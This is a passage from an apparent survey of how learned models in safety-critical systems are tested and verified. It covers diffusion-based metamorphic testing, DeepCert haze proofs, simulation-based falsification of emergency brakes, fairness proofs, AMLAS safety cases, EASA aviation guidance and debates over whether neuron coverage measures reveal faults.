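Newer tools mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps and can follow a written description. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion XL, to alter scenes from Udacity's driving simulator and test a steering network. Some tools also use language models for part of the test planning. In *AutoMT* (2025), a model that handles both images and text describes the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects in a scene. The program then searches a database for a metamorphic relation that suits the scene and creates the follow-up test.

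Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, start from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane. The colour of that vehicle is irrelevant to the requirement. Their definition of robustness is that if the model meets the requirement on an image x, it must also meet it on every version of x in which only an irrelevant feature has changed. SeFaR works as follows:

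1. An expert lists irrelevant features in a hierarchy, for example "vehicle in front", then "type" and "colour", then particular types and colours.
2. A diffusion model changes one broad feature in each image and leaves the rest of the scene as it was.
3. The program runs the tested model on the new images and collects the failures.
4. A model that answers questions about images looks for features that the failures share.
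5. The program repeats the process with those narrower features.

In the driving example, replacing the vehicle in front caused failures, and further rounds traced many of them to trucks and to blue, green and teal vehicles. Teal was not on the expert's list. The researchers also trained a network to detect big rocks in pictures from NASA's Mars rovers, and found that it failed in dust storms, which the available pictures did not include. This ability to suggest new conditions is an advance over DeepTest and DeepRoad, which could test only the conditions their authors had thought of. The method depends on the diffusion model leaving the vehicle's distance and lane unchanged.

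Ashmore and colleagues complained that such tools served particular applications, mainly driving. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to image search. Altering a query picture without changing its meaning should still return top results from the same category. The principle therefore applies beyond driving, but each application still needs its own relations between input changes and expected outputs.

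### DeepCert: proofs about haze

All of these tools test individual images, so a model might still fail at a density of fog that nobody tried. Paterson and colleagues address this by describing a condition with a single number, ε, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the full effect). Their formula for haze is

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 1 the whole image is the colour of the haze. For contrast, the formula is

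new pixel = (old pixel − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1

With ε = 0.5, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.7 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, so light areas get lighter and dark areas darker. For blur, each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, and a larger ε spreads the weights more widely.

DeepCert looks for the smallest ε at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. In its testing mode, it uses binary search, starting at ε = 0.5, then trying 0.25 if the answer is wrong or 0.75 if it is right, and continuing until the interval containing the threshold is narrower than 0.002.

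In its proof mode, DeepCert passes the problem to Marabou, a complete verifier that can use the Reluplex procedure. The original photograph and the haze colour are fixed, so the haze strength, ε, is the only unknown. The haze formula is linear in ε and acts like an extra layer in front of the network, with ε as its only input. Marabou searches for an ε between 0 and a limit p at which some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If there is none, the classifier is right for that photograph at every haze strength up to p. The hazy images lie on a single line through the space of possible images, but that line can extend much further from the original than an ordinary robustness proof could reach.

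Paterson and colleagues tested six networks on seven German speed-limit signs. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, was also best at most haze strengths, but a network with 98.4% accuracy overtook it above a strength of about 0.7. The second network was also better when the contrast changed. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car able to measure haze could switch between networks. One class of sign seemed almost immune to haze, but only because both networks gave that answer when shown only haze. A high robustness score can therefore be an accident, so an engineer should check what the model returns when the image contains no information.

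They then ran proofs on 30 images for each of the two smallest networks, and also calculated the ordinary robustness limit, the smallest change per pixel that causes an error. The two measures could rank the networks differently:

| Image | Network | Smallest harmful change per pixel | Smallest harmful haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 1B | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.451 |
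| 114 | 1B | 0.002 | 0.225 |

On image 4, network 1B tolerates a larger arbitrary change than 1A, but less haze. On image 114, the two networks are equal by the ordinary measure, which is the size of the arbitrary change they tolerate, but 1A withstands twice as much haze as 1B. An engineer who chose between them by the ordinary measure could easily pick the wrong one for a hazy road.

For all 30 speed-sign images, the proofs gave the same haze thresholds as the tests. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the proofs caught an error that the tests missed. One network misread a picture of a truck as a car at ε = 0.0723, read it correctly again at 0.18, and failed once more at 0.365. The test, a binary search, found only the last threshold. The network was wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25, so the search moved up from 0.25 and never examined weaker haze. A team relying on the test would have thought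 the network safe in five times as much haze as it was.

These results are strong evidence that proofs about realistic conditions are possible and can reveal what tests miss. But the proofs covered only haze, which the formula treats as uniform, and only the smallest networks, one of which classified 49% of clear CIFAR-10 images correctly. Similar proofs for contrast would be harder because the contrast formula divides by 1 − ε and so is not linear.

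### Simulation and the whole system

In a simulator, the model's output controls a virtual car, which changes what the camera sees next, so engineers can see what happens after the model makes a mistake. A photograph cannot show this. The simulator also supplies the correct answers, because it placed every object in the scene. Engineers can use the programming language Scenic to describe families of scenes, in which positions and other details can be random, and have the simulator generate examples. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes newer generators that learn from recorded traffic. One of them, RADE, produces vehicle movements at a level of risk the tester chooses. Mozumder and colleagues object that a simulator can vary only what its designers gave it parameters for, so they edit real photographs instead.

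Simulation's greatest advantage is that it can separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue that testers should look for errors that make the whole system break its requirements. If a classifier misses a car that is too far away to be a hazard, the error may not matter.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) works this out for an automatic emergency brake. The requirement is that the distance to a stationary car ahead never falls to zero. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the brake depends on a camera and an image classifier. The method has five steps:

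1. Simulate the system with a classifier that is always right, and record the starting speeds and distances that lead to no collision.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Find the cases that are safe with the first classifier but not with the second. The authors call them the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate pictures for the distances in that region, varying the other car's position and the brightness, and find those that the real classifier gets wrong.
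5. Simulate the complete system with those errors.

The first three steps save much work because they need no images. They also direct the search to cases where the classifier's output can determine whether a collision occurs.

The researchers applied this to AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and found from 1,000 generated pictures that it tended to miss a car in the middle of the road, between the lanes. In the simulation, an error of this kind led to a collision when the braking car started 45 metres away at 27 miles per hour, but not when it started at the same distance at 25 miles per hour. When they moved the other car to the side, where AlexNet recognised it, the braking car stopped in time even at 27 miles per hour. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar was already in control.

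In a second study, a network had to detect cows on the road in Udacity's simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the errors the search found made the car hit the cow. The same kind of mistake can therefore be harmless in one system and disastrous in another, and neither accuracy nor a robustness proof is enough to determine which.

A search like this can find collisions but cannot show that there are none. The paper states that nobody can expect to prove such complex systems correct, but suggests that dividing the problem in the same way could support proofs for simpler ones. The result also applies only to the system analyzed. If the manufacturer fitted a radar with a shorter range, more of the classifier's errors would matter, and the engineers would have to repeat the analysis.

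### Checks for unwanted bias

For a model that assesses loan applications, the relevant operating conditions concern the applicants. Ashmore and colleagues consider bias checks necessary where a model's context includes a legally protected characteristic such as age, race or gender. The same checks would be pointless for a road-sign classifier, so whether the requirements should cover bias depends on the model's context.

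In a simple metamorphic test, the tester changes only an applicant's recorded sex and sees whether the decision changes. NNV3 can prove that the decision would not change, a property that Tumlin and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. The tool can also check individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar decisions. For that proof, the other attributes can also vary within a set distance.

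They tested two small networks on the Adult Census data, a standard collection of records about people's work and income. The table gives the share of people for whom NNV3 proved the decision fair:

| Property | Network with 16 and 8 neurons | Network with 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 89% | 87% |
| Individual fairness, distance 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| Individual fairness, distance 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
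| Individual fairness, distance 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

Each counterfactual proof took less than a second, but at a distance of 0.10, proofs for the larger network took an average of 99 seconds per person. Even counterfactual fairness went unproven for more than one person in ten. The falling percentages are harder to interpret, because a larger distance also includes people who differ in ways that should affect the decision. Someone who knows the application area has to decide how similar two applicants must be to deserve the same decision.

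These proofs also do not compare groups. Suppose a lender's model ignores sex but favours occupations in which most workers are men. Changing the recorded sex would never change a decision, so the model would pass the counterfactual check, yet it might approve far fewer women. Other tools, including FairSquare and Justicia, use probabilities to address fairness between groups, and Tumlin and colleagues plan to add group properties to their own. Until then, a team that has to show equal treatment of groups needs a different check and needs to know the mix of people who will actually apply.

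## The case for a safety argument that combines kinds of evidence

A team could test a road-sign detector with a coverage measure, prove that it withstands some haze, estimate its failure rate and run it in a simulator, and still not know whether the car is safe enough to sell. The four results concern different inputs and depend on different assumptions, so the team cannot simply add them up.

Supporters of safety cases argue that all verification evidence depends on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only if the tests resemble the journeys the car will make. A robustness proof supports a safety claim only if the proved property is relevant to a hazard. Engineers have to justify these links because neither the test results nor the proof can establish them, and a regulator can check the justification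 only if it is written down.

An explicit argument also lets one kind of evidence make up for gaps in another. Suppose engineers prove that a detector recognises 1,000 photographed signs at every haze strength up to 0.5. The proof covers only those photographs, so they need tests on a large random sample of other signs. Neither result shows how thick the haze will be, so they need weather records for the roads where the car will drive. Together, the three could support a claim about driving in haze that none of them supports alone. A reader can see which part of the argument would fail if the weather records were wrong.

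### How AMLAS builds the argument

Regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case around a learned model. AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but a variant, AMLAS-RL, adapts it to systems that learn from rewards.

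AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Engineers work through them alongside development and return to earlier stages when they find a problem. Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks for the details of a particular system.

The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw an argument as a diagram. The top box contains the main claim. The boxes below it divide that claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each one. Boxes at the side record the context, the assumptions and the justification for each step.

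Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. For instance, an argument about a detector on a slow delivery robot may not hold for the same detector on a motorway.

### The verification pattern

The top claim in the verification pattern is that the model satisfies a particular safety requirement, and engineers fill in the pattern for each requirement. They support the claim with tests and, where possible, proofs, and they have to justify their choice of methods.

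One supporting claim is that verification is independent of development. This independence guards against data leakage, in which information from the verification data influences the model. Leakage can happen even if nobody trains on those data. Suppose developers produce 100 versions of a detector, each with a long-run accuracy of 95% at recognising signs and with errors unrelated to those of the others. If they test all the versions on 1,000 verification photographs, the highest-scoring one will probably score close to 97%. If they then select that version and report its score, they will overstate its accuracy.

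AMLAS therefore uses three data sets. Developers train models on the first and compare candidates on the second. People outside the development work collect and manage the third, the verification data. The model is tested on these data only after the developers consider it ready for release. Having outsiders collect the data also helps reveal gaps in training, because developers who forgot to collect pictures of snow-covered signs for training might forget them again when choosing tests.

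The pattern also includes a claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the requirement's intent in the system's operating context. Without this claim, a team could meet a target using only photographs taken on clear days. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data, unlike training data, don't have to be balanced or complete, and will tend to contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. Testing on such cases is a good way to look for failures, but a team that also wants a failure rate has to weight the results or draw a separate sample from the operational profile.

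Engineers must then argue that their test platform represents the one in the finished system. A detector may pass every test on a laboratory computer and behave differently in the car, where the software may store the detector's weights less precisely. In the road-sign example, the developers switch to a lighter software library for the car's computer and repeat the verification on that hardware during the deployment stage.

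If the team uses formal verification, it has to show that the properties it proves sufficiently represent the requirement's intent. Otherwise, it could present a correct proof that doesn't support the requirement, such as a proof about tiny pixel changes for a requirement about fog.

A verifier works on a mathematical model of the network and sometimes of its surroundings, so the pattern includes a claim that this model represents the real things well enough. DeepCert's formula, for example, treats haze as uniform, but real fog hides a distant sign more than a near one. A proof based on the formula could therefore be mathematically correct and still be wrong about a sign 80 metres away.

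The pattern has separate claims for the proof result and the test results. Most of the argument concerns whether those results are relevant, the question supporters of safety cases think engineers are most likely to get wrong.

### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical detector that finds stop signs in a car's video. They begin with the hazard that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers could decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver, then divide that number by the number of signs expected in 1,000 miles. If they allowed one miss and expected 500 signs, the car could miss at most 1 in 500.

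The requirements for the detector also depend on the rest of the car. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the car has several chances to notice it, but it must do so early enough to brake comfortably. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
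- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers make sense only as part of a larger system. At 30 frames a second, an error rate just under 1% allows almost 18 false detections a minute, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. The 95% requirement also needs a careful test, because a detector that misses every twentieth sign completely could still pass if testers combine the frames from all signs.

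The engineers next translate the three requirements into a measure that machine-learning developers use, mean average precision. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the detection a confidence score. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in a number from 0 to 1, and mean average precision is the average over the types of object. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by enough, measured as

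overlap = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box)

The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Paterson and colleagues chose this measure because it reflects missed signs, false detections and position, but a detector can reach 0.90 and still fail one of the original requirements. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the others and makes no false detections would score about 0.90, although the first requirement is to find 95%.

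Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three requirements. They could not do so with these numbers and would need a separate limit on missed signs. The figures are only illustrative, so the mismatch is not a serious criticism of AMLAS. AMLAS covers this step with a claim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's, and a reviewer who examined that claim should find the problem.

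A second requirement is that the detector maintains the same precision across a range of conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

There are 1,728 combinations. Some may be impossible, but the engineers in the example need data on every combination that can occur, and at 100 photographs each, they could need more than 170,000. Their pictures come from Germany, so they have to remove signs that don't apply on British roads. They also have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. For verification, they add extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

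Fog is especially difficult for this car's sensors, and the engineers want to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a highly competent human driver. They use DeepCert to find the fog level at which the detector no longer meets its requirement. In an illustrative graph, mean average precision falls below 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Paterson and colleagues say that if the fog level never exceeds 0.5 in normal operation, the engineers may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement.

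The limit of 0.5 was not measured on a real detector, and a real safety case would need more evidence. Weather services describe fog by how far a person can see, so someone would have to work out what visibility corresponds to 0.5. The comparison with a human driver would require testing human drivers in the same fog. The graph would probably have to come from tests rather than proofs, because the example uses the object detector YOLO, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods cannot yet handle networks of the size many industries use.

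### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, also wants applicants to connect several kinds of evidence. It distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that cooperate with people under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, published in March 2024, contains guidance for the first two levels.

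Much of this guidance concerns learning assurance, which is evidence about how a team specified, trained and checked a model. The first issue of EASA's concept paper divides learning assurance into steps that include managing requirements and data, verifying the trained model, and implementing it on its target system. The applicant then verifies the implemented model and checks it against the larger system's requirements for it. This second verification has much the same purpose as AMLAS's claim about a representative test platform.

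EASA described the first issue as usable but not definitive, and has since begun writing formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends it to maintain the current level of safety and to provide a framework that could later apply across aviation.

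The rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* said it was planned for 2026, but it had not been published when Ryan wrote. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems, learning by reward and symbolic AI (systems that follow explicit rules), and accepted comments on it until 12 August.

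In its paper for the September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA says the effort put into evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool may not need formal qualification if engineers fully and independently check everything it produces, but it does if they rely on its output in safety-related work without such checks. The same model can therefore need very different evidence in two organisations, so a safety argument has to describe how people use the model as well as how it performs.

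The agency has also examined where proofs could fit into this process. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a project with Collins Aerospace. The partners, who reported in April 2023, studied a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly change how an aircraft flies.

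The partners combined formal and statistical methods to assess data quality, the model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. They concluded that formal methods can support some of EASA's key certification objectives. This is encouraging because the case came from industry rather than a standard research data set. But they found that the tools need more development to handle larger problems, and called for research on models with many inputs. A bearing monitor is much easier to describe mathematically than a camera system, so the project is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a network that guides a landing.

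The industry standard that should provide more detailed methods, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. They expected a second ballot in March 2026 and planned to publish the standard that June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

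A companion report of use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027, so engineers will probably have the standard for at least six months before they have the use cases. The draft adjusts its objectives according to how a failure would affect safety, but it leaves information security and human factors to other documents. An applicant who follows it will still need to combine the resulting evidence with evidence on those subjects.

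### Roads and nuclear plants

Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. They stress that AMLAS covers only the learned component, so a team needs further guidance for the whole vehicle. One option is ISO 21448, which concerns hazards that arise when a vehicle's intended functions are inadequate. Even if a detector meets all its requirements, the car could still be dangerous if, for example, the braking software reacts too slowly.

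The nuclear industry puts even more weight on the whole system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends that engineers consider the complete system, including its human operators, before they focus their hazard analysis on the AI component. Adelard argues that testing alone is limited because testers cannot see how the model reaches its decisions and nobody has fully specified what the model should do.

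Adelard's approach suits cases where the surrounding system can tolerate uncertainty about the AI's reliability. Suppose a network helps steer a robot that moves nuclear material, and a separate device stops the robot whenever it leaves a marked route. Engineers may be able to argue that the site is safe without proving much about the network. They would still have to show that the device works and that stopping is always safe.

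The report also generally assumes that a model does not change after deployment. If a model kept learning, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

### Weak evidence in a well-ordered argument

Critics can object that a safety case may look complete even when its evidence is poor. The AMLAS patterns repeatedly use the word "sufficient", and the engineers who fill them in must decide what it means. They could attach a document to every box and produce an impressive diagram whose main claims depend on the opinions of a few experts. The people who write the argument may also work for the company that wants to sell the product.

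Small doubts also accumulate. Suppose the conclusion needs five claims to be true, a reviewer is 95% confident in each, and the doubts are unrelated. The reviewer should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. A diagram that shows all five claims as supported can easily make a reader more confident than that.

Supporters can reply that people make these judgements whether or not they draw a diagram. A manufacturer that publishes only a test score has also decided that its tests were sufficient, but an outsider cannot see why. With a written argument, the outsider can see the reasoning and challenge it. The argument in the stop-sign example includes the claim that a mean average precision of 0.90 guarantees 95% detection, so a reviewer can discover that it does not. This reply is convincing as long as somebody competent and independent reads the argument closely, because a safety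 case offers little protection if nobody challenges it.

Experience with AMLAS gives the reply some support. Researchers have used the method for a wildfire alert system, an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. For the AI Clinician, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model might contribute to them, which they would not have had to do just to produce a test score for the model.

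A tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer shows both a weakness and a strength of the approach. During deployment, users discovered a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the tool could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The safety argument had been incomplete, but the discovery led the team back to the hazard analysis on which it depended, so they could reconsider the requirements as well as the model.

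These applications show that teams can follow AMLAS, but not that it prevents accidents or helps reviewers detect weak evidence. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating the method through case studies. They also list unanswered questions, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the qualities they require in the data. An experiment could address part of the uncertainty by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed evidence, but only one group a structured argument, and counting the flaws each group finds.

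## Does high coverage mean that faults have been found?

Suppose the tests for a road-sign classifier reach 90% neuron coverage. A regulator can treat this figure as evidence of thorough testing only if test sets with higher coverage tend to reveal more faults. Ashmore and colleagues left open whether this is true, as part of challenge MV02. If it isn't, a team that reaches 90% could know no more about the remaining faults than a team that stopped at 50%.

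The experiments that introduced the first coverage criteria could not settle whether high coverage means that faults have been found. In the DeepGauge experiments, for example, adding adversarial images raised coverage but also doubled the test set. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of size in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. They started with 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs raised it to 64.50%. The larger test set therefore accounts for the whole increase.

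### The early critical studies

Fine-grained coverage criteria divide the neurons' possible outputs into a huge number of small regions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a preliminary study in which adversarial examples were spread throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A program that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find failures almost anywhere. Li and colleagues concluded that earlier tools probably found failures because of this search rather than because of high coverage. The finding also suggests that one correctly classified photograph in a region is poor evidence that the region contains no failures.

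Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined what happens when testers deliberately raise neuron coverage. They took two standard attacks, one of them PGD, and added a term that rewards more even activity among the neurons of a layer. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, which recognised digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of the test sets, with 64 results for each:

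| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that caused an error | 2 | 33 |
| Natural appearance of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of the model's answers | 3 | 21 |

This is a good reason not to generate images just by maximising neuron coverage. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to assess an existing test set, because the program had to raise coverage while also producing attacks, and the first aim may have made the attacks less effective. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that they found a lack of correlation, and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

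Chen and colleagues examined the assessment of test sets more directly. For nine pairs of data sets and networks, including one for speech, they built test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, with 500 sets for every combination of network, size and attack. Each set was a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. Among sets of the same size, neuron coverage and four DeepGauge measures generally had at most a weak positive correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors. The likelihood-based version of surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation for more than half of the nine pairs. Comparing a network's activations with its activations on the training data therefore seems more promising than counting activated neurons. But a team with a new model would not know in advance whether the correlation would hold for that model, and Chen and colleagues also found the surprise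 measures unstable and their parameters hard to set.

Even complete coverage can leave faults undetected. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report that they still found failures in unusual cases after neuron coverage reached 100%. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* compared several newer criteria and found that many were insensitive to a test set's ability to detect defects. Ordinary software has the same problem: Gay, Whalen and colleagues found that tests generated specifically to satisfy three structural criteria were less effective than random tests.

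*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage may only mean that the test data share the biases of the training data. This objection would apply even to a much better measure of neuron activity. If neither set includes snow-covered signs, for example, the network may have no neurons that respond to snow, so the tests could activate every neuron without including any photographs of snow. Someone who knows the operating domain has to notice the gap, perhaps with a list of conditions like those used for data coverage.

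### NLC and the argument over its design

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) accepts that the older criteria correlate poorly with the quality of a test set, and proposes a replacement, neural coverage (NLC). The paper argues that neurons are not independent units like statements in a program, because a neuron whose output is below the threshold still affects the next layer, and the outputs of neurons in a layer often rise and fall together. It therefore sets out eight requirements for a criterion, including that it should use the neurons' continuous outputs, account for the correlations between them, and need no settings chosen by the tester.

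NLC uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × (sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over all i and j)

A network's NLC value is the sum of the values for its layers. Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on nine networks for images and text. They report that NLC correlated well with the diversity of test sets and with the ability of those sets to reveal errors. They also report that fuzzing guided by NLC found more errors, and more varied ones.

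Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 review of NLC, object that the formula does not behave like a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If the tester adds two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance becomes

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

Coverage has fallen by more than a third, although the team has run every test it ran before and two more.

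Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and proposed counting new tests only if they raise the coverage value. The result then depends on the order of the tests, so a team that narrowly missed a target could meet it by reordering the same tests. If the tests with ±10 come first, coverage is 100 and the program ignores the other two. If the tests with ±5 come first, coverage is 25 and then rises to 62.5, for the same four tests. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of order by shuffling real test sets 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%.

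A target would be hard to set anyway, because NLC has no upper limit, so a team cannot convert a value of 62.5 into a percentage of what remains to be tested. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to make NLC as high as possible. A program that generates tests can follow that advice, but a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

The sum also hides information that NLC was meant to capture. For example, three neurons might each have a variance of 4. In one case, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In another, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of the volume that the outputs occupy, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They acknowledge that this would not fix the more basic problems.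 They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the other layers hardly affected the score.

The older criteria avoid the problems of order and falling values by counting regions, but someone has to choose the regions. Kim and colleagues leave open whether any criterion can use continuous outputs without such choices and still provide a stopping rule.

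### Erroneous inputs and merely noisy ones

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied NLC and several other criteria to transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their experiment separates the effect of an error from the effect of adding an altered input. For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. In the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it.

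Ren and colleagues then added each set of altered texts to the originals. On average, the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. In models that generate text one piece at a time, for example, the harmless texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the texts that caused errors raised it by 22.1.

Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 did better in the same models, with increases of 1.9 and 4.1 points. Many of the small differences were statistically significant, so the criteria are at least slightly sensitive to errors. But a tester who saw coverage rise by 22 points could not tell in practice whether the new inputs had exposed any errors.

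### Planted faults and real ones

Most of these experiments count wrong answers or successful attacks as faults. This is convenient because attack programs can produce thousands of them, but many may have the same cause. Kim and colleagues also argue that focusing on adversarial examples neglects ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong, which may matter as much or more when nobody is attacking the system.

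Mutation testing is another way to measure how good a test set is. Engineers plant faults in copies of a program, called mutants, and count how many mutants the tests detect, or "kill". In ordinary software, test sets that kill more mutants also tend to find more real faults. For learned models, a tool called DeepCrime plants faults that imitate common developer mistakes. A test set kills a mutant if its results distinguish the faulty model from the original. Training is partly random, so two models can differ even without a planted fault, and a careful tester has to allow for this.

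Kim and colleagues used this method to check an assumption in the evaluation of NLC. Yuan and colleagues had used an attack program to alter 1,000 test images too slightly to change the model's answers. They assumed that these images formed a weaker test set than the 10,000 originals and should receive a lower coverage score. Kim and colleagues created 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the original test images killed 44 of them, while images altered in the same general way killed 46. They explain that such alterations move images closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small fault is more likely to change the answer.

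A difference of two mutants is too small to rank the test sets, but it casts doubt on the assumed ranking. Some of the 57 mutants that survived the original images may contain faults with no noticeable effect on the model, which no test could detect. Others may contain harmful faults that the tests missed. A team has to distinguish these cases before it can interpret a score of 44 out of 101.

Planted faults are informative only if they resemble the mistakes people make, so researchers also need catalogues of real faults. Kim and colleagues cite one that a member of their group, Nargiz Humbatova, compiled with others. It shows that developers count errors in a model's code and badly chosen training settings as faults, as well as wrong answers. Such work addresses part of challenge MV01, which is to determine what errors are typical of learned models and how engineers can detect and prevent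 them. Work on the other part is less advanced, and Kim and colleagues say that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults for comparing coverage criteria.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of coverage can answer that it isn't meant to measure how well tests find faults. Guo and colleagues say that coverage indicates how thoroughly tests have explored a model's behaviour and guides programs that generate or select tests. Kim and colleagues, who criticise NLC, also insist that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a failure usually covers less of the program than a large set of routine tests that all pass. Similarly, a test set of only adversarial images might reveal many errors but leave most normal driving conditions untested.

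This is a fair reply to experiments based on the expectation that coverage rises with the share of adversarial inputs. It also reduces what a manufacturer can claim, because high coverage would show that the tests were varied, but not that they had found most of the faults.

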